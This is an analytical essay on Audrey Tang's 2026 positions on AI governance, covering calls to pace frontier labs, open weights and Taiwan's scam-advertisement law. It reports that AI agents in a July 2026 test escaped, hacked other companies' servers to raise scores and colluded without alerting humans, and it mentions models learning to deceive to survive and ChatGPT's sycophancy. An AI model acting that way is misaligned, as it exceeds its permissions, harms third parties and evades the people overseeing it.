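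Before the end of the month, 1,224 employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for "automated AI development", in which AI builds AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads it as a request to prepare for future coordination without changing pace now. Shapira had proposed something similar in January, and his off button would be one of the tools for pacing development.

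Tang read the letter very differently at a workshop in Tokyo on 31 July. In the reconstruction on SayIt, Tang took it as "a call to stop training AI as slaves" and to start thinking of AI systems as "agents of love". Tang argued that labs use evaluations to force models into obedience, and that models trained this way may become obsessed with their scores and break into other companies' servers to raise them. Altman had reportedly promised to deactivate the AI responsible, and Tang worried that later models would read about this in their training data and learn to deceive to survive.

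That may be a reasonable worry about training, but the employees asked for tools to control the pace of automated research. In Tokyo, Tang quoted this request and then interpreted it as a request for something else. Tang had also read a political programme into the extinction statement in 2023, but that programme at least addressed the risk the statement named.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

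At an event in Taiwan on 29 August, Tang gave a more specific rule, which was to experiment freely where harm can be undone and tighten control where it cannot (SayIt, 2026). Tang's model for handling reversible harms is the early internet, where two people could invent a protocol and try it without permission. As a warning, Tang cited industrial Britain, which took one or two generations to limit child labour.

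Tang described three layers of control. Before release, developers test a model for irreversible dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. After release, the public reports other harms, and the developer has to repair them within a set time and under a traceable version number. Developers then have to prove that they trained the next model on the revised rules. Tang complained that a model can now change overnight while keeping its name, so users cannot tell what they are running. Asked whether slow lawmaking would leave such rules out of date, Tang said that rules tied to one capability become obsolete at once, but that a principle such as the pedestrian's right of way still applies when cars get faster.

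The distinction is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Tang judged the harm to Hugging Face probably reversible, then said that the next break-in might hit a hospital. The same behaviour can cause reversible or irreversible harm, depending on where it happens. The July incident also took place during a test, so the testing that Tang relies on to prevent irreversible harm can itself cause harm. Developers would need to contain a dangerous model before they evaluate it, and perhaps not train it at all.

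### The September essay

By September the argument had become more public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the odds at more than 10 percent within ten years. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, dated 15 September, Tang (2026) called both friends and compared them to the first row of a breakwater facing a giant wave. Tang retold the July incident, adding that hundreds of agents had colluded and none had tried to notify a human. Axios confirms the escape and the hacking, but these details come from Tang.

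According to Tang, three days before the essay, Amodei had promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site at Anthropic, and Altman had quickly followed. Tang thought such promises inadequate because "whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead". Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Tang concluded that breaking the deadlock "takes shared rules, not just each company's conscience". OpenAI's pause in July shows that a lab will sometimes stop alone after a shock, but not that it would hold back for years while competitors continue.

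The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for an AI agreement than Tang's essay makes clear. Tang credits the treaty's deadline with making companies change refrigerants. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a country could not simply take over the business that others gave up. An AI agreement would need some equivalent of these trade restrictions.

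Until there are rules, Tang advises people to use small models for everyday tasks, stay free to switch models, and avoid working alone with an AI. Tang recommends that teams bring the AI into a group chat and ask it to explain its decisions, so that anyone who sees something wrong "can initiate a pause". The Chinese version, quoted by the journalist 林 (2026) in *AI 滅世在即？*, adds that there is still time if every workplace keeps the right to call a stop.

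This is good advice for an office, but it would do little about the danger that Coxon and Hubinger described. Someone in a group chat can stop a task but not a training run at a frontier lab. Asking a model for its reasons also requires trusting the answer, and in January Tang had warned that today's models might be hiding their intentions. Tang supported the advice by saying that, even before the protocol, consumers could choose a refrigerator that did not harm the ozone layer. But nearly all household refrigerators then used CFCs, apart from some ammonia models. Consumers did have a choice with aerosol sprays, which many Americans stopped buying in the 1970s.

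### The Japanese interview

On 21 September the Japanese television programme Hōdō 1930 asked Tang whether it was time to put the brakes on AI. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang answered that growing capability is good in itself and that the question is whether society's ability to check for damage can keep up. Tang compared AI to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that uses known to be safe, such as translation, "should keep accelerating", while computing power for systems even further beyond our understanding than rockets "should instead be directed towards areas known to be safe".

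Tang also explained why checks on AI are falling behind. Laws and habits had well over a decade to adjust to the internet and social media, but AI tools gain new abilities every month. Writing code, persuading people and solving mathematics problems each need a different kind of check. A system that can do anything is the hardest to check, while one built only to fold proteins is fairly easy. Tang said that if any of the checks falls behind, AI "may become impossible to stop".

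Tang's proposal amounts to a selective halt, although Tang denied that everything needs to slow down. A lab that has to give its computing power to translation cannot use it to train a larger general model. Tang did not say who would decide which systems are too poorly understood or who would move the computing power. To do either, governments would need to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what the owners are running on them. An international off switch would require much the same information.

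### A change of view or of emphasis

Tang's position changed mostly in emphasis. In March 2025, Tang had accepted that people should not rush ahead without being able to steer, and in January 2026 had called the off switch defensible. By September, after the July break-in and warnings from friends inside the labs, Tang was giving the case for restraint more prominence, but still did not call for a general pause.

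Tang's position on substitutes did change. In January, Tang wanted a new kind of inspectable model to exist before any ban on the old kind. In September, the alternatives were small models and single-purpose tools, which people can already use. If these count as substitutes, there is no longer a reason to wait. But a translation tool does not do the job of a general AI agent, so the labs and their customers would have to give something up. That makes Tang's September proposal harder to win support for than the ozone analogy suggests, since new refrigerants do the same job as the old ones.

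### The Taiwanese government's response

Taiwan's cabinet showed no interest in slowing down. By mid-September Amodei had urged the industry to advance its most capable models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. 謝 (2026) reported in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* that the cabinet's spokesperson, Lee Hui-chih, responded on 17 September by quoting the premier's slogan that computing power is national power. Lee said the government would continue its ten AI infrastructure projects and keep Taiwan's key place in the global supply chain. She also pointed to the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January, which sets out seven principles, including safety, transparency and accountability. An official of the national science council said the government would take two years to develop the act's risk-management rules.

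Tang is an ambassador for Taiwan's government, and both want useful AI to spread. Redirecting computing power from one use to another would not necessarily reduce demand for Taiwan's chips. But Tang wants international rules that bind frontier labs, while the cabinet answered the calls for restraint mainly with plans for growth. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agreement that withheld them from non-member countries, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, would depend heavily on Taiwan's cooperation.

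## Who should control advanced AI

Tang wants binding rules for the frontier labs and wants everyone else to depend less on those labs. On Doom Debates, Tang said that "the power concentration itself is a governance risk". This risk exists even when a company means well. In a 2026 interview for the podcast Open Commons, published on SayIt, Tang recalled that many people at Apple cared whether a grandmother in Taipei could make herself understood by Siri. But if Siri misheard her accent, she had no "repair path", as Tang calls it, and could only complain and hope, because nobody outside the company could fix the problem.

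### Mainframes and personal computers

Tang compares services such as ChatGPT with the mainframes of the last century. Mainframe users had only a terminal (a screen and keyboard connected to a shared central computer), and power gathered in large states and companies such as IBM. Personal computers, which Taiwanese manufacturers helped to spread in the 1980s, moved computing onto people's own desks. Tang likens an AI model that runs on a laptop to the personal computer.

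After a health scare in early 2026, Tang's father, a retired editor, began confiding in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that users tended to become strongly attached to. He asked himself who benefited and decided that it was whoever collected the subscription. The family then set up a model at home. Tang's mother wrote its only rule, that every reply should give him peace of mind and make him less dependent on the screen. Tang says it worked but acknowledges that this is one case. OpenAI's remedy was to withdraw GPT-4o, which Tang thought was unfair to the people who had used it healthily.

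Asked whether people would still use Claude and ChatGPT in five or ten years, Tang predicted that transcription, companionship and community work would move to local models, while long-range planning and strategy would stay with powerful central systems. Tang said pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, is "still cloud-only for now".

This concession limits the comparison, because the labs would keep the systems that plan over long periods, which are among those that most worry safety researchers. Local models could reduce the labs' influence on daily life while doing little about a lab that was close to superintelligence. The personal computer also didn't end the concentration of power in computing. IBM lost its dominance, but Microsoft and Intel soon dominated the personal computer industry.

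### The right to leave

One of Tang's remedies is portability. When phone customers can keep their number, they can switch companies more easily, so their current company has to keep satisfying them. Tang wants AI users to be able to move their context (past conversations, stored memories and instructions) between services in the same way. Tang already works this way, using an open-source program that keeps recordings and transcripts on Tang's own machine and sends each task to whichever model suits it.

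Tang gave Shapira a legal example from Utah, saying that from July 2026 people who leave X for a rival network will be able to take their followers and conversations with them. Utah passed such a law, the Digital Choice Act, in 2025, with an effective date of 1 July 2026. It requires social networks to provide an interface through which users can share their data with other services and keep it up to date. The law does not cover AI assistants, so it could be a model for Tang's proposal but does not yet show whether the proposal would work.

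Portability would shift power from the largest provider to its users and smaller rivals. It would do less to reduce the power of the labs as a group, because many people who left ChatGPT would go to another frontier lab. It could also intensify the race, since a lab with a slightly better model would win customers faster.

### Small models and open weights

Open weights let users keep the model itself. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet*, from October 2023, Tang told Green, who ran Google's Jigsaw unit, that citizens who proposed changes to an OpenAI or Anthropic model had to wait for the company to retrain it. With Meta's Llama, Tang said, a community could discuss changes and tune the model on its own.

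Tang is also interested in small models because of their cost. In an undated conversation on SayIt, Tang said that frontier models cost billions to train, whereas communities can adjust smaller ones together, using services such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker. AI agents also make it easier for users to replace software they dislike. According to SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), Tang told an audience in Taiwan that someone who needs better subtitling software can have an agent build it overnight.

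Tang is stricter than most companies about what counts as open. Access to a model's weights lets people confirm that it does not send their data to its maker, but does not show a nurse how to correct the model's mistakes, rule out a backdoor hidden during training, or give anyone a place to appeal. Tang wants AI to offer the four freedoms of the free-software movement: to use, study, modify and share. That would require access to the training data and methods, or at least an easy way to retrain the finished model.

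Local models still depend on the frontier labs. The one in Tang's home is Gemma 4, which Google trained. The family can keep using it without Google's permission, and Google cannot withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But they rely on Google or another large developer to produce the next one. Tang's remedy therefore gives more people control over how they use and adjust AI, while a few companies still decide what gets made. One alternative is for public institutions to train models. In 2023 Tang spoke approvingly of BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international group of researchers trained and released. Few groups could afford to do that at the frontier, where it costs billions.

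### The assembly on deepfake advertisements

Liability can put pressure on a company even when its users have no alternative. Tang's main precedent is Taiwan's law on scam advertisements, which Tang traces to the alignment assembly of March 2024. Official figures support part of this account.

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the 200,000 text messages drew 1,760 valid replies, just under 1 percent. The 447 participants met on 23 March in 44 groups (Tang says 45). The organisers matched them to the population by gender, age and residence, but not by education. About 88 percent had been to college, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with the organisers' target of 54 percent.

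The agenda was also broader than Tang's account suggests. The groups discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. They also questioned experts and answered the same questionnaire before and after the discussions. Tang says the proposals for warning labels, platform liability and slower connections each won more than 85 percent support, but the ministry published no vote on any of them. Its figures near 85 percent are for more general statements.

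| Share agreeing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose heavy fines for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that break the standards should be suspended until corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

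At least 71 percent must have agreed with both of the first two statements, even though the statements give primary responsibility to different parties, so legislators would still have a lot to decide. Discussion also made people more cautious about most of the proposals, especially the disclosure of algorithms. That may be a sign of good deliberation, but it doesn't match the description of ideas gaining support as they spread from room to room.

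The law followed quickly. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the act took effect on 31 July, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). These dates match the timeline Tang gave Shapira. The ministry described the assembly's influence modestly, saying the results would "correspond to" a draft that the cabinet had recently proposed. The act requires large platforms to verify advertisers' identities, publish transparency reports and act on fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice, according to the Taipei Times.

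Tang's figure of a 94 percent fall in scam advertisements comes from the ministry, as reported by Reuters. Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* also reports Taiwanese officials as saying that scam investment advertisements dropped sharply. But Tang's claim that there are "no deepfake ads anymore" is too strong. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024, and that TikTok had removed 45,063 in six months after reports from the authorities. These numbers do not measure how many people saw the advertisements, so they are consistent with a large fall but not with a complete disappearance.

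Enforcement has been uneven too. In August 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$2.5 million, roughly US$80,000, after Taipei's city government found 1,763 infractions. The Taipei Times reported that 1,686 involved missing information about advertisers and 77 late removals. Fraud as a whole did not fall steadily either. TVBS News reported cabinet data showing that the value of successful scams surged between March and May 2025.

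The episode is better evidence for compulsory liability than for citizens' assemblies. According to Communicate Online's summary of Meta's internal documents, the company's policy was to verify advertisers only where the law required it. Meta complied in Taiwan after regulators warned that fines could exceed its local profits, but the documents also show that its systems often rerouted the blocked advertisements to other countries. A government acting alone can protect its citizens from fraud this way, but not from a pandemic or cyberattack that someone abroad has caused with AI.

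### Tang's view of OpenAI, and ties to it

Tang has a mixed view of OpenAI. Tang criticizes the company for training ChatGPT on users' momentary likes and dislikes. For about three days in 2025, this made ChatGPT so sycophantic that, according to Tang, it would have agreed with anyone who claimed Tang was putting brainwave chips in vaccines. Tang sees the same fault in TikTok's feed and thinks connecting everyone to one central system encourages it.

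Central tuning also serves some communities badly. Tang described a model that wrongly diagnosed someone with malnutrition because most of the digitized material about that person's culture consisted of stereotypes. Tang wants communities to be able to correct such errors with their own data, but said this was very difficult with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's main model.

Tang praised another OpenAI product, gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that a community can run on its own machines. The community writes its own standards, and the model checks content against them and cites the rule it applied. Tang concluded that some of OpenAI's products fit plurality and others the singularity, and declined to judge the company as a whole.

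Tang has a conflict of interest in judging that product. Tang told Shapira about serving on the board of ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety tools, and said "we just launched" the model with OpenAI. OpenAI was also a founding partner of ROOST.

In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI* in 2023, Tang advised Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, on letting the public help decide AI policy. Tang later said this had led to OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs. Tang and the researchers Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on experiments in public input. In Anthropic's experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model, and the company trained a version on the result. Tang told Green that this version was equally capable and less biased.

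Tang has criticised OpenAI publicly despite these ties. The experiments left the companies free to ignore the public's answers, which is the weakness Tang sees in centralized AI. In a more recent, undated conversation on SayIt, Tang took a position that accounts for this, saying that the labs have already tried such methods in their research and that policymakers should now make them the baseline for every product.

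### Cybersecurity or non-proliferation

Tang has long argued that governments should treat AI more like computer security than like nuclear weapons. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*, from autumn 2023, Tang described non-proliferation as a threshold of uranium enrichment that almost nobody may exceed, though everybody may take part below it. That October, the US government adopted a threshold for AI by requiring developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

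Cybersecurity workers assume that every system has flaws and that somebody has already broken in. They pay outsiders to find the flaws, give the maker time to fix them before publishing them, and rehearse their response to an attack. Tang wanted the labs to adopt this culture through open red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to expose its weaknesses. A neutral body would collect the findings and share them among labs without revealing trade secrets. This would shift power by giving the public evidence that only the labs now have.

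Tang also distrusts secrecy as a defence. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Mario Fritz*, Tang recalled the old American export controls on encryption and said it would be a mistake to think only proprietary systems are safe. At the meeting with OpenAI, Tang asked whether the company had held back open-weight models because non-proliferation had given them a bad reputation. James Hairston, who led OpenAI's international policy, promised to find out. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

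The comparison with cybersecurity doesn't hold for repairs. If a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker sends out an update, and most users want it. Nobody can update every copy of a model's weights, which protects Tang's father from Google's decisions but would also protect a terrorist. People who want a dangerous capability will keep the version that has it, and they can also retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests.

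Tang conceded part of this to Fritz, saying that open and fine-tuned models lower attackers' costs and that defenders who try to detect fake content will have to spend more and more. Tang proposed verifying senders instead. Taiwan's government moved its text messages to a single number, 111, so people can assume that a supposedly official message from any other number is fake. Tang also wants everyone to have a local AI that screens what they receive. The public reports new types of scam advertisement, and an AI system recognises repeats, asks any celebrity shown whether the video is authorised, and arranges its removal if it is not.

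These defences suit fraud and impersonation, where the main problem is knowing who sent something. They would do nothing against a pathogen designed with an open model. Tang's rule of August 2026 is to tighten control where harm is irreversible. For such dangers, this suggests keeping the most dangerous weights closed, since publishing them is also irreversible. That would bring back a threshold of the kind Tang dislikes, based on what a model can do rather than on the computing power used to train it.

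The evidence so far does not justify closing every model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version performed worse than o3, a closed model the company already sold, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. This supports releasing gpt-oss in 2025, but not a more capable model later. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, the company could pause its own training, but it could not have paused other people's copies if the weights had been public.

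### Tang and the advocates of speed

Tang agrees with accelerationists that useful AI should spread quickly, and is closest to Buterin's d/acc. On Doom Debates, Tang called accelerating defence and decentralization "all well and good" but emphasized the third "d", democracy, which is also the concern of the 6-Pack of Care. Shapira objected, as he had to Buterin, that hard hats would not protect people on an island from a struggle between superintelligences. Tang replied that defences would improve as the threat grew, because communities would train their own AI systems and upgrade their institutions. This works only if the defenders can keep up, and the labs would still own the most capable systems.

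Tang also welcomes official support for open models. In an undated conversation on SayIt, Tang cited the White House's AI action plan, which warns that Beijing may set the standard for open models if the United States does not, and described the result as a "race to the top" on the risks of centralization. But the plan, published in 2025 as *Winning the Race*, aims for American dominance. Washington wants more open models so that the world will build on American ones, while Tang wants them to prevent anyone from dominating.

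Tang disagrees with many accelerationists about where rapid AI development should lead. In another undated conversation on SayIt, Tang contrasted a "vertical race" towards escape velocity with a "lateral diffusion" of capabilities that each community can steer. Tang also doubted that replacing humanity with "some other silicon-based stuff" was worthwhile, adding "Unless you're the CEO". In the Open Commons interview, Tang called recursive self-improvement the most overrated idea in AI safety, but admitted to sharing some of the worry about it. Tang's alternative is eight million small systems that communicate with one another, with none in charge.

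Having many of those systems would not be enough to make them independent. If most were adjusted copies of a few models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, they could share the same blind spots and hidden backdoors, and one flaw could affect millions of communities at once.
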